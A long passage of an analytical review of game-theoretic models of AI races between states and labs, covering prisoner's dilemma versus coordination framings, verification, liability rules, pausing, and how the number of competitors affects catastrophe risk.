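Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any two governments that take AI seriously enough to worry about its safety will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Each would be tempted to break out of a treaty and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is not a useful precedent. A state can own nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if attacked. On Ash's account, building AGI and using it are the same act, so a state that has held back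 has nothing to retaliate with.

Ash's argument shows why a state would hate to be the only one that held back. But holding back alone is the worst outcome for a state in both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Anyone who claims the race is a prisoner's dilemma also has to show that a government would race even if it knew its rival had stopped.

Aschenbrenner's argument comes closer, because a government that expects the winner to dominate might want that position for itself. In the RAND game, that expectation corresponds to a large A − B. A belief that haste almost guarantees victory also raises G. If x falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the earlier example, G doubles to 32, and a cost of 30 no longer deters either country.

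Both countries will also accelerate if only one government has this ranking. Suppose one country puts c at 10 and the other at 30, with G at 16 for both. The first accelerates whatever the second does, and the second, which would have preferred mutual restraint, accelerates in response. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way, so their main results don't cover this case.

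Governments may also greatly underestimate the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction. Their governments would then act on a low C even if the true value was high. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are changing, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. But a government can sign such a declaration and still consider defeat worse than a 15 percent risk of disaster.

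### The case for racing as a problem of trust

The only change to the ranking that the coordination game needs is that each state must prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states do have this preference. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want above all to survive.

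On these assumptions, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the system was ready, or steal the system and erase the lead. A state that escaped both dangers could still lose control of the system. One able to defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, which would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing could destroy the liberal democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

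This is a good reply to anyone who treats victory as safe and certain. But it shows only that victory is worth less than advocates suppose, and even that victory could still be worth more than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate the chance of losing control, so their conclusion depends on judging that the three dangers together are large enough.

One of their examples shows how a state could still choose to build. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it builds. But the 20 percent depends on what China plans to do, and an agreement that reduced it below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

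*Against racing to AGI* reaches the same ranking by adjusting illustrative payoffs. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. It then lowers mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, lowers racing alone to 3 because a lead might not be decisive, and raises mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would have benefits of its own. Lowering mutual racing to 1 doesn't change either side's best choice, since racing is still better than restraint when the other side races. The case for a coordination game therefore depends on the other two adjustments.

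The paper adds that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too, so the belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

### Does a pause stop the race or slow it down?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* puts the argument for trust into a formula. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get 0. If one side builds it, it loses control with probability q, which costs both sides D. Otherwise it gains V and the other side loses the same amount. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. A state whose rival has paused prefers to pause too when qD is greater than (1 − q)V, or:

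q > V/(V + D)

If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the risk must exceed 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The harm from losing the race does not appear in this condition, although the gap between first and second place is central to both the RAND game and the Roussel model. Restraint means something different in the essay than in the other two models. In the essay, if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence, so neither has to fear a rival's victory. In the other two models, somebody always wins, so a careful state still loses half the time to an equally careful rival and can reduce that chance by racing.

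A verified ban and a promise to be careful could therefore lead to different games even if the governments' fears were the same. A ban removes the danger of defeat for as long as it holds, whereas governments that only promise to be careful are still competing and have a reason to cheat. But a ban also gives up the benefits of the technology, which careful development would eventually provide.

States that value those benefits highly may face no dilemma. Suppose victory is worth 10, defeat costs 2 and disaster costs 90. If the risk of disaster is below about 4 percent, both sides prefer mutual racing to a mutual ban. Between 4 and 10 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 percent they are in a coordination game. Governments in the lowest range would have to be convinced that the technology was dangerous before assurances about their rival would matter.

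The essay argues that the leaders of AI companies already take the risk seriously enough for cooperation to be possible. It notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. A 10 percent risk would be just enough for cooperation if they thought disaster was nine times as bad as victory was good. If they thought it was only twice as bad, the risk would have to exceed 33 percent. A commenter on the essay pointed out that leaders who hope AI will let them live much longer might value victory very highly. Company leaders' estimates are also weak evidence about how governments would rank the outcomes.

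### How much trust is enough?

In a coordination game, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is sufficiently likely to do the same. In the RAND game, accelerating always gains G, but it adds the loss c only if the rival holds back. A country should therefore hold back when the chance that its rival will do so is greater than G/c. With G at 16 and c at 30, that threshold is 53 percent. If c rises to 160, it falls to 10 percent. A worse disaster never removes the equilibrium in which both race, but it reduces how confident a country must be in its rival's restraint before holding back itself.

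A worse defeat doesn't change the type of game in the essay's model, but it does mean that a state needs more trust in its rival before it should pause. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 percent and disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should pause if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If defeat is three times as bad, it needs to be 62 percent sure. Ash's worry about being left defenceless is therefore a reason for stricter inspections, even if it does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

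These numbers support Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification can be useful without being perfect. They also argue that verification might be easier for superintelligence than for most weapons. States often reject arms control because inspections that could prove compliance would also expose military secrets. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and states could keep these separate from their military computers. Katzke and Futerman accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed.

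They go too far, however, in suggesting that it might be enough for each state to show that it is rational. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the coordination game. Two governments that know each other to be rational can still both race, because racing is the best response to a rival that is expected to race. Each government needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, such as an inspection regime or a record of keeping agreements.

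A state can also improve its position by slowing its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant choice for both. Adding repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, or "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

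Repetition therefore makes matters worse in Root's model but can make restraint stable in the RAND game. The RAND result requires that a country can still retaliate after its rival cheats. If the rival could cripple the country's programme through sabotage or a first strike, the threat to start racing again would deter cheating much less.

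## Two models of timing: does a larger shared disaster slow the race?

In the RAND game, the prospect of a worse disaster makes a state less eager to race only while its rival holds back, because a state whose rival accelerates will suffer the harm from a disaster anyway. Two models from 2026 examine the same problem in races where players choose when to deploy a technology or when to stop developing it. In one, the size of the disaster has no effect on when players deploy, while in the other, greater danger makes them stop sooner.

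### How a disaster can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are close to building AGI. Whichever deploys it first pays a cost I. The system is worth V and is safe with probability p. If it is safe, the second mover gets a share S of the value and the first mover gets the rest. If it isn't, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are:

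First mover: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Second mover: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines because the disaster harms both states, whoever deployed the system. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

Advantage of going first = (1 − 2S)pV − I

A state that must go either first or second therefore prefers to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p), however large D is.

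Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 10, p is 0.8, D is 200 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Going first is better if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If it is worth 40, the first mover's expected payoff is −18 and the second mover's is −40. If D rises to 1,000, the expected payoffs fall to −178 and −200. Both are much worse off, but going first is still better by 22.

A state with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p). That threshold is 62.5 when D is 200 and 262.5 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in this range deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger disaster raises the upper threshold but not the lower one, so the region widens. (The proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

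The likelihood of disaster does not cancel in the same way, because the first mover is less likely to collect the prize if AGI is less likely to be safe. If p, the probability that AGI is safe, falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the lower threshold rises from 12.5 to 20.

### When a larger disaster speeds up the race

A state may believe that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts the chance of safety at p for its own system and at p′ for its rival's, and the winner takes everything, the advantage of going first becomes:

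pV − I + (p − p′)D

Now D matters, but a larger D makes the state more eager to deploy. With p at 0.8, p′ at 0.7 and D at 200, the last term adds 20. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy AGI even if the only benefit were keeping the rival from going first. Tan calls this term the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

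The premium can also be negative. A state that put its own chance of developing AGI safely at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8 would wait until AGI was worth about 43, compared with 14 if it thought them equally safe. But if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival, at least one is wrong, and both hurry.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms governments, would not slow the race unless it led them to change the payoffs. It would raise their estimates of D, which either cancels or adds to the saviour premium. But it could also make a government doubt its own system, which would lower p and raise the threshold for deployment.

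### Making the first mover pay or share

A loss that both states bear cancels out, so Tan adds a penalty that only the first mover bears if its AGI proves unsafe. In the example, a penalty of 200, equal to D, raises the threshold for going first from 12.5 to 62.5, which eliminates the suicide region. But a state that deploys at 62.5 still ignores its rival's losses. A penalty of 400 raises the threshold to 112.5, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two states taken together. Tan calls this the "double liability rule" because the penalty is twice D.

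Nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Because the forfeit would be certain, it could be much smaller than the rule suggests. Losing 80 for certain costs as much in expectation as a 20 percent chance of losing 400. Even so, the deposit would be impossibly large if D stood for human extinction, and Tan thinks the rule would work best for severe but survivable accidents. Rival states would also need someone they both trusted to hold the deposits.

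The other remedy is to raise S, the second mover's share. The suicide region closes when S reaches:

(1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D)

In the example this is 44 percent, or 49 percent if D is 1,000, so the winner would have to give up almost half the prize when the disaster is severe. As with the windfall clause, states could share income this way but not a military lead.

Tan expects monitoring to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, because a state can wait if it sees that its rival is years from deployment. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

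### A race with an upper limit

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competing firms would stop without an agreement.

The firms develop a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's advances. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate of this disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it drops to zero once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep earning profits from what they have built.

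Once a firm's rival has stopped, a little more development raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. The firm should continue as long as the percentage gain is greater than the chance of disaster. For example, if another month of development would raise profits by 3 percent, the firm should continue if the risk is 2 percent but stop if it is 4 percent.

When two equally advanced firms reach the point where either should stop under this rule, each can end the race by stopping. The other sees this at once and stops too, because its rival's technology is now frozen. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology never advances past this ceiling in any equilibrium. They also find a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything.

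In one of their examples, progress raises the value of a firm's technology at a rate of 0.3 and also wins it a larger share of the market. When the firms are level, the extra share is worth another 0.5, so the ceiling is where the hazard reaches 0.8. Equal progress leaves both shares unchanged, so the firms would do best together by stopping when the hazard reaches 0.3. The hazard grows by about half with each unit of development. Its starting level determines the rest:

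| Starting hazard | Best stopping point for both firms | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more dangerous technology makes the firms stop sooner, and in this example they stop so much sooner that the total risk falls. Safer technology can therefore lead to more disasters, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

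But the ceiling is far from safe. With a starting hazard of 0.2, the firms would do best to stop at 1.0, when the chance of disaster is 22 percent, but in one equilibrium they continue to 3.5, when it is 78 percent. With a starting hazard of 0.4, both would be better off never starting, yet in every equilibrium they go to at least 0.9.

These results concern how likely a disaster is, whereas Tan's D is how bad it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster wipes out a firm's future profits but does it no other harm. If it also did harm equal to twice those profits, a firm facing a frozen rival would stop at a third of the hazard at which it otherwise would. A worse disaster would therefore slow this race too.

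### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

A firm that stops first is worse off if its rival doesn't notice for a while. The rival keeps advancing, which reduces the firm's profits, and the hazard continues.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 1, so if time is measured in years, a race that never stops ends in disaster after a year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, and the firm discounts the future at 0.1. (This example breaks the paper's requirement that the discount rate be above 0.25 here, but the payoffs are still finite.) Since the hazard exceeds 0.5, both firms stop immediately if each can see the other stop.

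With a delay, racing forever can also be an equilibrium, but only if the average delay is at least:

(hazard − own gain + harm from rival) / (discount rate × own gain)

In the example this is 0.75/0.05, or 15 years. With a delay that long, the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of noticing before disaster strikes. But measured in years of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping beside a rival that never notices is worth 0.74, so a firm that stops first risks little for a small chance of a large gain.

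Doubling the hazard raises the limit from 15 to 35 years, so greater danger makes restraint easier even when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. Doubling the harm from a rival's progress raises the limit from 15 to 20 years. A rival's progress hurts a firm for as long as the race lasts, but if the firm stops, the harm continues only until the rival notices. This would matter for military technology, where a rival's progress causes much of the harm.

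If the delay is shorter than the limit, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium of this example. But each firm would prefer its rival to stop first, so both may keep racing past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay. Even if the delay is above the limit, both firms stop in some equilibria.

### When a rival may never stop

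So far both firms are rational and know it. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% (low trust) | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
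| 9% to 17% (middle trust) | Either rational firms all stop at once, or nobody stops |
| Above 17% (high trust) | Rational firms can all stop at once, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

In the high-trust region, two rational firms might still hold out against each other, but the chance that they race forever has an upper limit. That limit is about 4 percent if each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be rational.

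The thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth far more than a race, which is also why the firms can tolerate a long delay. Even above 17 percent, the world isn't safe, because a single firm that never stops eventually causes a disaster. If each firm has a 90 percent chance of being rational, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one isn't, so the risk of disaster is at least 19 percent.

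Faster detection doesn't always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes two years on average, rational firms can all stop at once. If it takes 15 months, each would rather keep going until it sees its rival stop, so neither ever stops. If it takes six months, a rational rival would respond quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which rational firms are certain to race forever. Two rational firms could still race forever up to 73 percent of the time.

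### What happens if a player holds back?

The two models differ mainly in what a player can expect if it holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys immediately, so holding back doesn't reduce the risk. In the basic version of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will stop too, which ends the danger.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this matters. Under deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so Tan sets the payoff from waiting at about 0. The threshold for a first strike is then (I + (1 − p)D)/p, which rises with D. With the earlier numbers, the threshold is 62.5, the same as for a state with no rival.

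The cases in between are easy to work out. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the state holds back, and suppose both get 0 if neither deploys. When the winner takes everything, the state deploys if:

pV > I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D

The disaster's cost, D, stops affecting the choice only when q, the probability that the rival deploys, is 1. If AGI is worth 40 and D is 200, the state deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 45 percent likely to do so. If D is 1,000, that threshold rises to 89 percent. So a worse disaster makes a state more willing to wait unless it is certain that its rival will deploy. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a one-shot choice, a large enough disaster cost also makes the leader pause.

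Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. The RAND game describes the choice before the race begins.

A better defence supposes that both states expect the value of AGI to rise to 62.5, where deployment would be worthwhile even without a rival. Each expects the other to deploy at that point, so each prefers to go slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, back to where the value is 12.5 and going first is no better than going second. Two states that would both rather wait could therefore end up in the suicide region. But this argument holds only if they expect the value to reach the upper threshold, and a larger D raises that threshold. If the disaster would be so bad that neither state could ever gain from deployment, neither has a reason to expect the other to start.

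The cancellation also fails if waiting makes AGI safer. Suppose a state holds back and its rival deploys somewhat later, when p has risen from 0.8 to 0.85. The second mover's expected loss is then 30 instead of 40, and the threshold for going first doubles to 25. If D is 1,000, the threshold is 75. Tan's model assumes that safety improves with research time, but it leaves out this benefit of waiting because it compares the two roles at a single moment.

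Whether a rival can see a firm stop also matters, because a firm that stops in secret doesn't change what its rival does, and the hazard continues as if it hadn't stopped. In the constant-hazard example, a firm does better to keep racing if its rival would never notice that it had stopped.

The hazard must also end, or at least fall, when the firms stop. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at its highest level after both firms stop. The ceiling then depends mainly on how fast the hazard is growing, because stopping can't remove the existing danger. If the hazard is constant, stopping doesn't make a firm safer, so it has no reason to stop. In the market-share example, their formula no longer gives a ceiling, whatever the starting hazard. An existing danger acts like Tan's D, since the firm bears it either way.

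*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follow-up by the same two economists, lies between these cases. Firms can pause and restart, and the risk continues during a pause, but safety research advances steadily and eventually catches up. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but pacing, in which the firms jointly keep to the speed of safety research, is not. When the hazard is intermediate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. Greater danger can therefore slow a race even if a pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, as long as the pause gives safety research time to remove it. Faster safety research also favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the technology.

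Fudenberg and Koh say that their model may also apply to states, such as the United States and China. A state's security tends to fall as its rival's technology advances, much as a firm's profits do in the model. But a government could restart a programme in secret, so evidence that it had stopped would be less conclusive than in the model. In the model, the hazard also comes only from developing the technology. If armed forces kept using dangerous systems after development stopped, the case of a persistent hazard would fit better.

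### Waiting to learn from a rival

Competition can also delay deployment. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first and perhaps deploy it later. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Testing detects only some unsafe systems. A firm that deploys first keeps the larger share of the market if its rival enters later. When the two systems are similar, each firm can learn about its own system by watching its rival's.

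Suppose the systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 1. Firms that share the market also share these gains and losses. Each firm's expected payoffs over two periods are:

| | First mover keeps 60%, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems | First mover keeps 90%, tests catch 90% of unsafe systems |
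|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deploying alone | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Waiting while the rival deploys | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Both wait | 0.09 | 0.14 |

In the middle column, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival deploys, the firm learns from the result without taking the risk. Both therefore wait, although they would earn slightly more if both deployed. Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry. In the right-hand column, the first mover keeps so much of the market that deploying is always better. Both firms deploy, although they would earn more if both waited, an outcome Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

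As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the model's outcome shifts from a race to the bottom towards insufficient entry, and then to a range where both firms rightly wait. Danger slows this race because the harm falls on the firm that deploys, as the penalty does in Tan's proposal, so it doesn't cancel out of the firm's choice between deploying and waiting.

Insufficient entry lowers the firms' joint profits but doesn't necessarily harm anyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe system would do great harm to society, the best outcome is that neither firm deploys early, unless later benefits matter much more than earlier ones.

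Greater similarity between AI systems makes a rival's deployment more informative, which encourages waiting. But it also raises the chance that both systems will turn out to be safe and that the firms will compete later, which makes a head start more valuable. Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely when the first-mover advantage is large relative to the risk.

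A state might similarly let its rival field a new autonomous weapon first and learn from the rival's accidents. This works only if the waiting state can see the failures and survive them, and if the rival couldn't dominate it should the weapon succeed. In the example, if the first mover kept the whole market, a firm that let its rival deploy first would get nothing, however much it had learned.

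## Two models with many competitors: does adding racers add risk?

Most race models have two players, but several companies are building advanced AI, and governments can change the number of competitors by allowing mergers or funding their own projects. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, though they can lower it when capabilities are private. In two 2026 models of competing firms, a more crowded race is more dangerous. But an economist who worked on one of them had found a year earlier that two competitors are more dangerous than many. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how the players' choices affect the risk.

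### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it brings a disaster for everyone. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

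The following game is not theirs, and its numbers are invented, but it has the same trade-off and leads to the same findings. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The risk of disaster equals the share of the winner's resources that went into speed. A safe victory is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster costs every firm 50, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If the industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take five years on average with a small pool of resources and six months with a pool ten times as large. In equilibrium, the share that firms spend on speed, and therefore the risk of disaster, is:

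| Number of firms | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 14% |
| 2 | 31% | 27% |
| 4 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 35% | 36% |

A firm with no rivals spends on speed only because it is impatient, while a firm with rivals can also use speed to take the prize from them. If it wins, the risk it brings replaces the risk a rival would have brought, so its haste adds less to the total danger than it would if the firm had no rivals.

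### Racing towards an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms below which each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. When there are more firms than that, each expects to lose from it, but they all race anyway.

In the example, the critical number is 2 plus the ratio of the prize's value to the cost of disaster, or 4. With eight firms and a large pool, each firm has a one in eight chance of winning and faces a 36 percent risk of disaster, so it expects to lose about 10 when AGI arrives. If it withdrew, it would give up its chance of the prize but still face the danger from the other seven, and its expected loss would be about 18. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Tan's "suicide region" for states rests on similar reasoning.

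The article suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds every firm would free each from the pressure to keep up. However, a company might also call for regulation because it hopes the rules would burden its smaller rivals.

The critical number also determines how extra resources affect risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk of disaster when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. In the table, the larger pool lowers the risk with one or two firms, doesn't change it with four, and raises it slightly with eight.

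In the example, this happens because firms go from wanting AGI sooner to wanting it later once there are more of them than the critical number. When there are few firms, part of their spending on speed comes from impatience. With ample resources AGI will come soon anyway, so they have less to gain from hurrying and can put more into safety. When there are many firms, each has a reason to hold back because it wants AGI later. But if its rivals have ample resources, AGI will come soon whatever it does, so holding back gains it little time.

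Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. To apply this advice, a government would need to know whether its industry had more or fewer firms than the critical number. In the example, the critical number is 3 if a disaster is as bad as victory is good, but 12 if it is a tenth as bad.

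The economists also see merit in a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. It would add a competitor, but it could lower the risk by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful.

### Why two competitors can be worse than ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race is most dangerous with two competitors. In the model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the player's version stronger, but if anyone loosens them beyond some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a disaster. The risk to everyone therefore depends on the least careful player. In equilibrium the players are equally careless, because a player that was stricter than its rivals would be weaker without being any safer.

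If the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, the risk in the safest equilibrium is:

risk = 1 / (1 + N(N + v) / ((N − 1)rv))

Here N is the number of players, r is the decisiveness of the contest, and v is the value of winning compared with the cost of disaster. With v at 0.1, the risks are:

| Number of players | r = 3 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
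| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

When a player has many rivals, loosening its restrictions a little is less likely to change who wins. The extra danger to the player is almost the same, because a disaster would kill it no matter how many others also died. As the number of rivals grows, the expected benefit of loosening restrictions therefore falls faster than the risk to the player.

In the Armstrong model with unknown capabilities, the opposite happens. Extra rivals leave the temptation to cut safety unchanged but weaken the deterrent, because each team is less likely to win and only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster.

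Polborn's result holds only if winning is worth no more than the loss from a disaster. If winning is worth more, three players are more dangerous than two. The result also assumes that newcomers are no keener to win than the existing players, because the keenest player determines how careless everyone is. If a third player with v at 0.3 joins two players with v at 0.1 and r at 3, the risk rises from 6.7 to 15 percent. Another equilibrium always exists, in which every player drops all restrictions because the others have.

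### A month of delay in a race between labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models competing AI labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. A disaster at any lab destroys the future value of every lab.

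Delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but people also use dangerous systems for longer. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers the risk. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, a month of delay is worthwhile for the industry if its value exceeds the monthly discount rate, ρ. The prize doesn't come into it, because some lab will win whatever the speed. A lab that races alone has two further reasons to hurry. A disaster would ruin N labs, but it counts only its own loss, which is 1/N of the total. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the value of that month is at least:

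Nρ + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N at 3, ρ at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, a lab's hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. At this κ, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee a win.

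The table shows the results for three labs when Gan removes the contest for the prize, makes each lab count all the harm from the hazard it adds, or does both with a common rule:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all the harm | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
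| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent is an input to the model, not an estimate of the real danger. Gan takes it and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it can't show that they would.

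The common rule also nearly halts capability research, which gets only 0.06 percent of computing power. The labs finish within 69 months only because the model assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold by then. If the rule could delay AI by no more than a year, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the risk would still be 47 percent.

### How much of the extra risk comes from the contest?

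Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. But if the labs already count all the harm, the risk is 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the same reduction. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

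The contest also matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 44 percent on average. Below about 12 percent, discounting and the uncounted harm are enough to make labs spend half their computing power on capability research, even without a contest.

In the surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger range from 5 to 10 percent. Gan points out that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these overall estimates, which include slower futures. Even so, someone who thinks the danger is fairly low should attribute the race less to the prize and more to the harm that labs don't count.

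### What another lab adds

When Gan varies the number of labs and leaves the technology and the prize unchanged, the results are:

| Number of labs | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth lab has no further effect, because four labs already spend everything on capability research except the 5 percent set aside for safety. Each lab brings its own computing power, unlike the firms in the fixed-pool model, so a newcomer takes none from the others.

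These figures assume that four labs create no more danger in total than two at the same speed. In another version, each lab adds its own full hazard. The hurdle is then highest with three labs and lower with four or five, so each lab can become more careful as more labs join, as in Polborn's model. But the total risk rises with every lab from the first to the fifth, because more programmes could cause a disaster.

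The danger of adding racers therefore depends partly on whether their risks add up. In Polborn's model they don't. If the unknown is a fact about the technology, such as whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, a second bomb of the same size adds no danger once the first has proved safe. But if each lab can make its own mistakes, ten careful labs could be more dangerous than two slightly careless ones. Loss of control could result from a hidden flaw shared by labs that use similar methods, or from separate failures in each lab's security and testing.

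### When one lab holds back

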